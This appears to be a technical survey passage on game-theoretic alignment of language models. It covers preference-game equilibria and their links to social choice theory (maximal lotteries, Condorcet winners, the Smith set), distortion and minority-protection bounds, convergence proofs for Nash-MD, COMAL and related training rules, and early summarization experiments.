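The contrast is sharpest with no KL penalty. The fitted scores are close, at about 0.033 for y₁, −0.033 for y₂ and 0 for y₃. If the reference policy gives each answer equally often and the penalty strength β is 0.1, RLHF would produce y₁ 45% of the time, y₂ 23% and y₃ 32%. At β = 0.01, it would produce y₁ 96% of the time. The penalty makes the switch less abrupt, but the reference policy may not reflect what people want.

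Munos and colleagues consider the equilibrium more aligned with the diversity of human preferences. It keeps all three answers in use, but its probabilities don't match the shares of people who support each one. If type 1 becomes rarer, y₂ becomes more common, even though type 1 favours it. The answer that becomes less common is y₃, about which type 1 has no opinion.

### The equilibrium as a voting rule

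This equilibrium, which Kaufmann and colleagues call a von Neumann winner, predates language models. It is known as the maximal lottery in social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into group decisions. Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984) described it as a voting rule that may choose at random. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the preference game leads to the same rule if people with no preference pick each answer equally often. A linear program can compute it for a short list of answers (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026), but a language model has far too many possible answers for that.

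A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer. Liu, Long and colleagues proved that, without ties, the equilibrium consists of a single answer exactly when a Condorcet winner exists, and that this answer is the Condorcet winner. In the colour example, the equilibrium is to always answer blue. If there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium mixes at least three answers.

Those answers all come from the Smith set, the smallest group of answers whose members each beat everything outside it. To see why, suppose that an equilibrium policy sometimes gave an answer from outside the set. An opponent could copy only the part of the policy that lies inside. The opponent would draw against that part and beat the rest, which contradicts the half-the-time guarantee. (If the policy gave no answers from inside the set, any member of the set would beat it.)

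Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked which other payoffs keep this property. They replaced the win probability t with Ψ(t), where Ψ is any function that is continuous at 1/2. The equilibrium always stays within the Smith set exactly when

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2

The log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)), satisfy both conditions, so the exact size of the payoff matters little. This helps in practice because a trained preference model only approximates the true probabilities. The model needs to identify which answer the majority prefers in every pair, and its probabilities for the two orders of a pair need to sum to one. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use don't guarantee that these probabilities sum to one.

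Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no non-random voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable requirements. One requirement is that irrelevant options, such as green in the colour example, shouldn't affect the choice between the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt, which shows that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy versions of these requirements for random choice.

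They also tested the colour example on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, with 2,048 simulated comparisons per population. RLHF drove the model to answer red almost every time, and a game-based method drove it to blue. When the only options were red and blue, both methods led to blue. When the preferences formed a three-way cycle, the game-based model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one arbitrary colour. The experiment confirms that training can follow the theory when there are three one-word answers and known preferences.

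### How common are cycles?

If real preferences rarely form cycles, this extra machinery may be unnecessary. Liu, Long and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that cycles are common. There are six ways to rank three answers. When they drew the shares of people holding each ranking at random, about 6% of the resulting populations were cyclic. For n answers and at least three people, they also proved that

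probability of a cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. With enough answers, a cycle is almost certain.

Neither result was measured on real annotators. The theorem assumes that each person draws a ranking at random, with the appeal of the best answer at most a fixed multiple of the appeal of the worst. This may describe a set of competent answers to an open question, but not a set that includes gibberish. The theorem also counts cycles anywhere, including among answers that a good policy would never give. In a four-answer example from Liu, Long and colleagues, three answers form a cycle and the fourth beats them all, so the equilibrium puts no weight on the cycle. But they also prove that, under the same assumptions, Condorcet winners become rare as the number of answers, n, grows. With three people, the probability of a winner falls roughly as 1/√n, and with many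 people the rate approaches 1/n.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, lists where cycles tend to appear: in near ties between answers that differ mainly in style, in subjective tasks, and between groups of annotators who disagree. Its pipeline corrects or down-weights labels that create cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. This is sensible when the labels are mistakes, but it can also erase real disagreement between groups.

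The size of the majorities matters as much as the number of cycles. In a cycle where every contest splits 51 to 49, always giving one of the three answers has an exploitability of only 0.01, compared with 0.17 in the cycle with two-to-one majorities.

Cycles can also come from the judge. Munos and colleagues suggest starting the preference model from a language model that picks between two answers. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that language-model judges tend to produce cycles when answers are almost equally good or when each is best on a different criterion. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that such cycles may arise from adding up several orderings that are each consistent. An equilibrium for such a judge may mix answers because of cycles in the judge's preferences, even if people agree on the best answer.

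In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well if it violates almost every basic axiom of social choice. As summarized in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), their answer is that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities and Condorcet winners when a single evaluator labels each pair. If the data contain one label for every pair, a Condorcet winner wins all its comparisons and so has the highest win count. In the colour experiment, by contrast, each pair had nearly 700 labels from people who disagreed. But with one label per pair, the "majority" is one person, and another evaluator might have chosen differently.

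The argument for using a game applies whenever a population's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, even if they contain no cycles, as in the colour example.

### Questions with one right answer

The equilibrium randomizes between answers only if no answer beats all the others. This matters for arithmetic or medical facts, where answering at random seems unsuitable. If most people prefer the correct answer to each alternative, the equilibrium gives that answer every time, even if the majorities are slim. In Liu, Long and colleagues' example with four answers, one answer wins 53%, 52% and 51% of its comparisons with the other three, and gets all the probability.

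This argument works only if people can recognise the correct answer. If 51% of people prefer a fluent mistake to the correct answer, the equilibrium is the mistake, and maximising a reward learned from the same data does no better. Where a program can check the answer, developers don't need a preference game.

Mixing does little harm when the answers are different wordings of the same facts. It is harder to defend when the answers contradict each other, because two people who ask the same question may get incompatible advice. Some apparent disagreement may come from missing context. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that a reply suitable for a comedy show may be inappropriate at work. If the prompt doesn't mention the setting, the preference model averages over both settings, and the policy may answer at random when it should have asked which one applies.

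### What comparisons don't reveal

A comparison shows which answer a person prefers, but not how strongly. In the colour example, suppose each person's first choice is worth 1 to them, their second choice 0.9 and their last choice 0. Red is then worth 0.94 on average and blue only 0.6, so the majority's choice is much worse for the group. If second choices are worth less than 1/3, blue is better. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes how the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options, sometimes against an intense majority.

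Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion. For any population, they divide the highest average utility that an allowed policy could achieve by the average utility of the trained policy. Distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. Each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model and chooses the first of two answers with probability σ(k × (utility of the first − utility of the second)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and k measures how reliably people choose what they prefer.

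Randomness in people's choices can shift the equilibrium to the better colour, because people who barely care choose almost at random. At k = 5, the three people who slightly prefer blue to red choose blue only 62% of the time, while the other two choose red more than 99% of the time. Red therefore wins 62% of comparisons and becomes the equilibrium. At k = 20, the three choose blue 88% of the time, so blue wins 53% of comparisons and the equilibrium returns to blue, the worse colour.

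The half-the-time guarantee leads to a bound on distortion. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

2σ(k(u − v)) − 1 ≤ (k/2)u − (2σ(k) − 1)v

Let u be the utility of an answer from the equilibrium policy and v that of an answer from the policy with the highest average utility. The left side is then the equilibrium policy's margin of victory. Its average can't be negative, because the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time. If W is the equilibrium policy's average utility and W\* the highest possible, then

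0 ≤ (k/2)W − (2σ(k) − 1)W\*, so W\*/W ≤ (k/2) / (2σ(k) − 1)

| k | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Bound on distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

At k = 5, the equilibrium policy therefore achieves at least about 40% of the best average utility. Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee more from one comparison per person, because populations with different utilities can produce identical comparisons. For large k, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad. If both methods must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, the equilibrium policy's guarantee still holds, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k or be unbounded, depending on how developers choose the pairs of answers to compare. These results describe worst cases with unlimited data, and typical losses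 may be much smaller.

### What happens to minorities

Suppose that 51% of people prefer y₁ to y₂ and the other 49% prefer y₂. The equilibrium policy always gives y₁. This meets the guarantee of winning at least half the time against every other policy, but 49% of people never get the answer they prefer. The guarantee covers only the average over the population and does not protect any particular group.

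One alternative is preference matching, in which the policy would give y₁ 51% of the time and y₂ 49%. With Bradley-Terry scores, the target is to give each answer a probability proportional to exp(r). Shi and colleagues proved that the usual kind of preference game can't achieve this in general. If the payoff depends smoothly on the ratio of two answers' target probabilities, and is constant when the answers are the same, it can't guarantee that the target is the game's only equilibrium, whatever the target is. The proof doesn't hold if the payoff can depend on the total number of possible answers, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown. A single learner can reach exactly this target more easily, through RLHF with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives all answers equally often.

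Liu, Long and colleagues are more optimistic about minorities, because the equilibrium mixes several answers when no Condorcet winner exists. That is an advantage over a policy that collapses to one answer, but the three-type example shows that the probabilities in the mixture don't correspond to the sizes of the groups.

Averages also hide how support for an answer is distributed. Suppose everyone has a 60% chance of preferring one answer to a rival, while 60% of people always prefer a second answer to that rival and the rest never do. Both answers win 60% of the time. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object to the standard game for this reason and replace the average payoff with a risk measure, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Their main version applies this measure to the opponent's answers, so it penalises an answer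 that beats most rivals but loses badly to a few. Protecting groups of people requires the more general version, which applies the measure across annotators or other groups and needs data on who chose what.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let the policy depend on what a service knows about each user. If half of users value the first answer at 1 and the second at 0, and the other half value them the opposite way, any policy that treats everyone alike averages 0.5, while a policy that depends on the group can average 1. If groups don't overlap, developers could solve one preference game per group. Overlapping groups are harder because a user who belongs to several can receive only one policy, and K groups can create up to 2^K combinations of membership. Their algorithm learns a single policy that gives every listed group the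 same worst-case distortion bound that the equilibrium gives the whole population.

A test of the algorithm used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and separate ratings to measure welfare. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for the ordinary equilibrium method. The algorithm requires a list of the groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use, and an unlisted minority gets no guarantee of its own.

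## Which training rules reach the equilibrium, and which circle it?

Every preference game with finitely many answers has an equilibrium policy, which wins at least half the time against any rival, but training has to find it through small changes to one model. The obvious method is self-play, in which the model is repeatedly trained to beat its own latest version. When preferences form a cycle, self-play can move the model further from the equilibrium at every step.

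### A policy that chases itself

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. The equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. Start from the probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and write P(y ≻ π) for the probability that answer y beats a random answer from policy π:

- A: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.50
- B: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.38
- C: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.62

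The best response to the starting policy is to answer C every time. The best response to always answering C is always answering B, then always A, then always C again, and the cycle repeats. Each of these three policies has an exploitability of 0.3, compared with 0.12 for the starting policy.

Real training moves in smaller steps. The standard rule is mirror descent, which looks for a policy that beats the current one but charges it for moving:

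π_{t+1} = the policy π that maximises η P(π ≻ π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_t)

The solution multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the answer's win rate, then rescales:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

Here η is the step size. With η = 1, the first step gives (0.598, 0.177, 0.225). C has gained, as it should, but the distance from the equilibrium, KL(π\* ‖ π), has risen from 0.1446 to 0.1475. The change in distance at any step is

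log[average of exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)), over answers y from π_t] − η P(π\* ≻ π_t)

The equilibrium policy wins exactly half the time against every policy in this game, so the last term is η/2. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents, which is also η/2 because a policy wins half the time against itself, so the distance never falls. Each step increases it by roughly η²/2 times the variance of the win rates, so smaller steps only slow the drift. The same argument covers every game whose equilibrium gives every answer positive probability. If one answer beats all the others, mirror descent with small enough steps converges to it.

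### The average converges, at a price

In the example, the first 100 best responses include C 34 times and A and B 33 times each. A policy that mixes answers in those proportions has an exploitability of 0.003, while the current policy's exploitability is still 0.3.

The general explanation uses regret, which is the extra reward a player would have earned by giving the best single answer at every step against the same opponents. The win rate of an answer against an average of policies is the average of its win rates against each of them. In self-play the learner earns 1/2 per step. So after T steps,

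exploitability of the average policy = regret / T

With a suitable step size, mirror descent's regret over T steps grows no faster than √T, so the exploitability of the average strategy shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Reducing exploitability by a factor of ten may take a hundred times as many steps.

Chains of best responses don't have this guarantee. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a cycle in which b beats a and c beats b with probability 0.9, while a beats c with probability 0.8. Best responses still visit each answer equally often, but the equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), so their average converges to a uniform policy that loses to c 53% of the time. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, corrects this by best-responding to the average of all past policies instead of the latest one.

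An average policy is easy to store when the policy is a table of three numbers. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a thousand past versions would need 16 terabytes, and each reply would have to come from a version chosen at random. Averaging the weights into one model takes less storage, but it doesn't average the models' probabilities. Munos and colleagues use a moving average of weights in a variant called Nash-EMA, and say it only approximates the mixture of past versions. For language models, researchers therefore want last-iterate convergence, where the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

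### Adding a penalty to the game

One way to stop the circling is to switch to the KL-regularised game, in which both players pay the KL penalty:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

τ does the same job as β in RLHF. At the equilibrium of this game, which we can write π_τ, no shift of probability between answers helps. This gives the condition

π_τ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π_τ) / τ)

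RLHF's best policy has the same form, except that it uses a fixed score instead of the win rate. Here, the win rate depends on the policy itself, and economists call such a solution a quantal response equilibrium. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the concept in 1995 to describe people who choose better actions more often but still make mistakes. The standard version corresponds to a uniform reference policy.

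To see why this equilibrium is unique, suppose that two policies p and q both satisfied the condition. Take logarithms of both conditions, subtract, multiply by p(y) − q(y) and add up over all answers. The left side becomes KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p). The right side is

[P(p ≻ p) − P(p ≻ q) − P(q ≻ p) + P(q ≻ q)] / τ = [1/2 − 1 + 1/2] / τ = 0

Both KL terms must then be zero, so p and q are the same policy. The two players can't have different policies at equilibrium either, because equilibria are interchangeable and each policy would also form an equilibrium with itself.

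The penalty has a cost. Take the cycle with 0.8 majorities and use the starting policy (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) as the reference:

| τ | Regularised equilibrium (A, B, C) | Exploitability in the original game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57, 0.17, 0.26 | 0.122 |
| 0.1 | 0.40, 0.21, 0.39 | 0.055 |
| 0.01 | 0.33, 0.32, 0.35 | 0.004 |

At τ = 0.5, the solution π_τ is slightly more exploitable than the reference policy. For any τ, an opponent who always gives answer y can beat π_τ by at most τ × log(1/π_ref(y)) beyond an even split. This limit is useful when there are only three possible answers. But if the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of about 0.6, the logarithm is about 51. With τ = 0.1, the limit is then about 5.1, which is too large to rule out any win rate.

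### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD to reach the regularised equilibrium with the current policy alone. Each step begins by forming a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) × π_ref(y)^(ητ)

The next policy is then the one that does best against this mixture, minus a charge for moving away from it:

π_{t+1} = the policy π that maximises η P(π ≻ m_t) − KL(π ‖ m_t)

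π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) × exp(η P(y ≻ m_t))

In logarithms, the update is a weighted average of two old policies plus a bonus for winning:

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ log π_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ m_t) + constant

The convergence proof tracks the distance from π_τ:

1. Mixing gives KL(π_τ ‖ m_t) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ ‖ π_t) + ητ [KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref) − KL(m_t ‖ π_ref)].
2. The improvement step gives KL(π_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π_τ ‖ m_t) + η [1/2 − P(π_τ ≻ m_t)] + 2η².
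3. Added together, the bracketed terms equal η [1/2 − P_τ(π_τ ≻ m_t)]. This can't be positive, because π_τ at least draws against every policy in the regularised game.

What remains is KL(π_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η². Each step removes a fraction ητ of the distance and adds an error of at most 2η². To make the errors die away, the step size has to fall over time. With η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), induction gives

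KL(π_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1))

The bound depends heavily on τ but not on the number of answers. At τ = 0.1, it takes about 80,000 steps to guarantee a distance of 0.01.

### Playing the mixture or playing yourself

Online mirror descent, applied to the same regularised game, differs from Nash-MD in only one place:

| | Nash-MD | Online mirror descent |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy to improve** | mixture m_t | mixture m_t |
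| **Opponent** | mixture m_t | current policy π_t |
| **Update** | m_t(y) × exp(η P(y ≻ m_t)) | m_t(y) × exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) |
| **Charge for moving** | KL(π ‖ m_t) | KL(π ‖ m_t) |

We can work through one step of each by hand with a uniform reference, η = 1 and τ = 0.5. The regularised equilibrium is then also uniform. The mixture is proportional to the square roots of the current probabilities, which makes it (0.464, 0.268, 0.268). Against it, A, B and C win with probability 0.500, 0.441 and 0.559, compared with 0.50, 0.38 and 0.62 against the unmixed policy.

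| | A | B | C | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.145 |
| Mirror descent, no penalty | 0.598 | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.147 |
| Mixture alone | 0.464 | 0.268 | 0.268 | 0.035 |
| Online mirror descent | 0.462 | 0.237 | 0.301 | 0.039 |
| Nash-MD | 0.464 | 0.252 | 0.284 | 0.036 |

Only the mixing with the reference policy moves the policy toward the equilibrium here, and it does so because the reference happens to be the equilibrium. The update that raises the win rate then moves the policy away again, but less so in Nash-MD because its opponent is less lopsided.

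However, training against a milder opponent can change where the policy settles. If online mirror descent stops moving, its policy satisfies the equilibrium condition exactly. With a constant step size, a policy at which Nash-MD stops moving satisfies a similar condition, but with win rates measured against the mixture, so it is generally slightly off π_τ. Nash-MD therefore needs shrinking steps to reach π_τ.

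Later proofs give stronger guarantees for online mirror descent. Liu and colleagues show that with a constant step size η of at most τ/(τ² + 0.5), each step multiplies the bound on the distance by 1 − ητ/2. A run that starts at the reference policy has an initial distance of at most 1/(2τ), since the penalty on π_τ can't exceed what it gains in wins. At τ = 0.1, this guarantees a distance of 0.01 after about 630 steps, compared with 80,000 for Nash-MD. Both figures are upper limits, and Nash-MD may need far fewer steps than its bound.

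### Looking one step ahead

Plain mirror descent drifts because it replies to the policy it is about to abandon. It would do better to reply to the policy it is about to adopt, but it doesn't know that policy yet. Extragradient methods, such as mirror-prox, make a guess. They take a trial step, measure win rates against the trial policy, then go back and take the real step using those win rates:

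π_trial(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η P(y ≻ π_trial))

In the example without a penalty, the trial policy is (0.598, 0.177, 0.225) and the real step leads to (0.593, 0.179, 0.228). The distance falls from 0.1446 to 0.1418, whereas the plain step raised it. Each step requires two rounds of sampling and two rounds of training.

Optimistic methods save the second round by assuming that win rates will change as they did last time:

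π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(2η P(y ≻ π_t) − η P(y ≻ π_{t−1}))

Both methods can reach the equilibrium of the original game, but how fast the current policy gets there depends on the update rule and the game. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) summarises the known rates. Extragradient and optimistic versions of ordinary gradient descent shrink the gap at a rate of 1/√T, and can't do better in the worst case. Accelerated versions achieve 1/T, with constants that grow as a power of the number of actions. Under the optimistic multiplicative rule above, the average policy converges at a rate of log(d)/T for d actions. The current policy also converges eventually, but in some games it can take arbitrarily long.

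Dependence on d matters more for language models than for board games because a language model can have 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers. At that size, polynomial dependence on d is impractical, but the natural logarithm of d is only about 1,150.

### Moving the reference policy

COMAL and Magnetic Preference Optimization keep the stability of the penalty but remove its bias. They solve the regularised game, make its solution the new reference policy, and solve again:

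π_{t+1} = the equilibrium of the KL-regularised game whose reference policy is π_t

This is the ideal that extragradient methods approximate, because each new policy is a reply to itself. The equilibrium condition gives an exact account of the progress:

KL(π\* ‖ π_t) − KL(π\* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) + [P(π\* ≻ π_{t+1}) − 1/2] / τ

Neither term on the right can be negative, because π\* never loses more than half the time. So each round brings the policy closer to equilibrium by at least as much as the policy moves. In the example with τ = 0.1, starting from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the first round gives (0.40, 0.21, 0.39) and the second gives (0.30, 0.30, 0.40). The distance drops from 0.145 to 0.038 and then to 0.010, and the exploitability drops from 0.12 to 0.055 and then to 0.030.

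Liu and colleagues prove that the current policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game for any τ above zero. Their theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives a positive probability to every answer the initial model can produce. This excludes games in which one answer beats all the others, because the equilibrium then gives the others zero probability. The formula above covers those games when the list of answers is finite. The distance can't fall below zero, so the bracket must shrink to zero, which happens only if the policy converges to the winning answer.

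Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, start from magnetic mirror descent, a rule by Sokota and colleagues in which the reference policy acts as a magnet:

π_{k+1} = the policy π that maximises P(π ≻ π_k) − α KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_k)

This rule is online mirror descent on the regularised game, with a step size of η/(1 + ηα). With a fixed magnet and small enough steps, the distance from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 + ηα per step. A stronger magnet speeds this up but moves the regularised equilibrium further from the original one, so Wang and colleagues move the magnet to the latest solution and repeat.

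In practice it is hard to tell when the policy has solved the current regularised game, so Wang and colleagues replace the magnet after a fixed number of steps. They replace the opponent at the same time, so that only one extra model has to stay in memory. Liu and colleagues prove that COMAL still converges with approximate solutions, provided that each round makes enough progress. They say the magnetic method's theory covers only exact solutions, although Wang and colleagues also cite a theorem for approximate ones.

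Liu and colleagues tested these rules on their lopsided three-answer cycle, starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3):

- Plain mirror descent circled outwards, and its gap stayed large after thousands of steps. Iterative IPO and SPPO, two training methods for language models that carry out or approximate the same update, did likewise.
- Iterative DPO, which assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, jumped between policies that gave almost always the same answer.
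- INPO, a version of online mirror descent with a fixed reference, converged to the wrong point. With their setting of τ = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium is about (0.27, 0.28, 0.45), which has an exploitability of 0.03 in the original game.
- COMAL used INPO for 25 steps at a time and moved the reference 200 times. Its gap fell towards 10⁻¹¹.

Wang and colleagues report a similar problem in Kuhn poker, where the current policies of standard deep reinforcement learning methods stayed far from equilibrium. These games are small enough to check the answer exactly, so the results confirm the theory, but they don't test whether it carries over to text.

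Reaching the original equilibrium isn't always desirable. Munos and colleagues add the penalty partly because a preference model is more accurate on answers like those in its training data. If the reference policy moves during training, that protection is gradually lost, and the trained policy may end at an equilibrium that reflects the preference model's mistakes.

### Turning an average into a current policy

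Cai and colleagues found a way to turn average convergence into last-iterate convergence without designing a new learning rule. Each player runs an existing algorithm in private but plays the running average of its suggestions. The private algorithm needs to know how each action would have done against the opponent's latest private policy, which nobody played. Because payoffs are linear, the player can work this out:

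u_t = t × (payoffs observed at step t) − (u₁ + … + u_{t−1})

The private algorithms then behave exactly as if they had played each other directly, and the policies actually played are averages of the private ones. If the private algorithms use the optimistic rule and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, neither player in a two-player zero-sum game can gain more than 4 log(d)/T by deviating at step T, where d is the number of possible answers. With 10⁵⁰⁰ answers, lowering this bound to 0.01 would take about 460,000 steps. The bound holds at every step. If it only had to hold at the last step, the problem would be trivial, because a player could run any method for T − 1 steps and then play the average.

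The reduction changes little for language models, because one network must still represent an average of many policies. It also requires the payoff of every possible answer at each step. If players see only the result of the answer they gave, the guarantee weakens to a rate of (d/T)^(1/5), ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of possible answers and T is the number of steps. With 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers, this guarantees nothing in any feasible number of steps.

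### When preferences are almost consistent

The bounds so far don't depend on how strongly preferences cycle. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove rates that depend on how far preferences depart from a simple scoring rule. Let U(x, y) be the margin by which y beats x, measured as the win probability minus 1/2, divided by τ. If U were always a difference between two scores, its sum around any three answers, U(x, y) + U(y, z) + U(z, x), would be zero. Koriyama and Liang define D as the largest error that remains when U is fitted as well as possible by the sum of one term for x and another for y. D is at least a third of the largest sum around any three answers, and at most that sum.

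In the cycle with 0.8 majorities, each margin is 0.3/τ and the best fit is zero everywhere, so D = 0.3/τ. Koriyama and Liang's version of mirror descent updates the opponent first, then the policy. With the right step size, each step shrinks the distance bound by a factor of 1 + 1/D². At τ = 0.1, D is 3 and the factor is 1.11, so starting from the reference policy, the distance is guaranteed to be at most 0.01 after 59 steps. With 0.51 majorities and the same τ, D would be 0.1 and the factor would be 101.

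When D is below 1, the policies converge even if each player repeatedly jumps to its best reply under the penalty, with no limit on step size. In the example, this holds for any τ above 0.3. The first reply, made to the reference policy, is the RLHF solution with each answer's average win rate as its reward. When D is small, the second reply includes the main correction for cycles, and later replies add little. Two rounds may therefore capture most of the benefit if real preferences are nearly transitive.

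The step-size limit is hard to apply to language models. Finding the best value requires an estimate of D, and keeping steps small requires samples from a geometric mixture. The formula for the mixture is simple, but its normalising constant is a sum over every possible response. Mixing next-token probabilities is practical but generally produces a different distribution over whole responses.

### Learning the game from comparisons

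Most of these theorems assume that the learner has access to the payoffs. In training, its only information about them comes from comparisons between answers, mostly ones it is already likely to generate.

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show how badly this can go. They construct a game in which INPO, with n comparisons per round for T rounds, stays a constant distance from equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

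4n(T + 1) ≤ δ × exp(1/(4τ))

By this formula, with τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the learner can still be stuck 90% of the time after about 1.8 billion comparisons. At τ = 0.1, the formula rules out almost nothing. The learner gets stuck because the reference policy hardly ever produces the informative answers. This is a worst case built for the proof, and typical prompts may be far easier.

Nan and colleagues' remedy, ENPO, trains an additional explorer policy to find opponents that expose poorly understood parts of the game. It also adds a term that keeps the main policy close to its own recent answers. They prove that ENPO removes the exponential dependence on 1/τ. The proof assumes a finite set of policies that includes nearly all the ideal updates, which nobody can verify for a neural network.

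A learner with a fixed dataset can't explore. Suppose the data show that A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, but include no comparisons of A with C. If C beats A by the same margin, the equilibrium is a third each. If A beats C, the equilibrium is to answer A every time. The data fit both games equally well, and more comparisons of the same pairs wouldn't help. The safest policy gives A two thirds of the time and B one third, but its exploitability is 0.1 in either game. A single-learner problem requires good data about the best policy, but a game also requires data about the replies that could beat it. Nan and colleagues mention an offline method by Ye and colleagues that handles limited data by using conservative estimates.

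### From tables to neural networks

The first assumption to fail is that preferences are known exactly. The update rules use P(y ≻ π), an average over every answer the opponent might give, but training estimates it from a few sampled answers. Cai and colleagues report that the best known last-iterate rate for zero-sum games with noisy payoffs is about T^(−1/7). At that rate, ignoring constants, reducing the gap to a tenth would take ten million times as many steps.

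The preference model also makes errors that don't average out, because a policy trained to win tends to find the answers that the model overrates. If the model were wrong by at most 0.02 on every pair, its exact equilibrium would have an exploitability of at most 0.02 under people's true preferences, but its errors are probably larger than that on some pairs.

The theorems also treat a policy as a table in which each answer has its own adjustable probability. A network shares its weights across all answers and prompts, so raising the probability of one answer changes many others. Gradient descent on a sampled loss only approximates each update. COMAL tolerates such errors if every round makes enough progress, but developers can't measure a model's distance from an equilibrium they don't know. A player's payoff is a simple function of its probabilities but a complicated function of the network's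 weights, so training can stop at a point where no small change to the weights helps, even though a better policy exists. None of these bounds limits how much worse that point can be.

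## Do models built towards an equilibrium give better answers?

The convergence theorems guarantee little about a network trained for a few thousand steps on sampled answers, so researchers test these methods by comparing answers. In most studies, another language model picks the better of two answers, and researchers report the win rate.

### The first test: summarizing Reddit posts

Munos and colleagues presented the theory of Nash-MD and ran an early test of it. They fine-tuned T5X-L, a Google model, to summarize Reddit posts, then used the fine-tuned model as both the starting model and the reference policy. The payoffs came from a preference model with 3 billion weights, fitted to 92,820 human comparisons. Its predictions matched human choices on about 78% of test pairs, against 76% for a reward model of the same size. They trained each policy for 10,000 steps. To compare two policies,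 they had PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model not used in training, judge 2,000 pairs of summaries.

Each of the main policies trained against a geometric mixture of the current policy and the starting model, and they differed only in the weight on the starting model. A weight of 0 is pure self-play, and a weight of 1 makes the starting model a fixed opponent.

| Weight on the starting model | Wins against the starting model | Wins against the RLHF model | Lowest win rate against any of the 13 other models |
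|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3% | 48.9% | 40.8% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 53.0% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 42.5% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 47.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 36.9% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% | 14.8% |

The policy with a weight of 0.125 beat all thirteen others. The results don't change smoothly with the weight, so some of the differences between neighbouring rows are probably due to chance. Munos and colleagues warn against treating the table as evidence that their method is better than RLHF, because the two approaches learned from different models of preference and nobody tuned each method separately.

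The policy in the last row was trained only to beat the starting model. It won 94% of its matches against that model but only 15% against the RLHF model. One likely reason is that the starting model is too easy to beat. When almost any competent summary wins, good and excellent summaries get nearly the same payoff, which leaves little signal for further improvement. If the opponent also improves, matches stay close and the payoff still reflects differences in quality.

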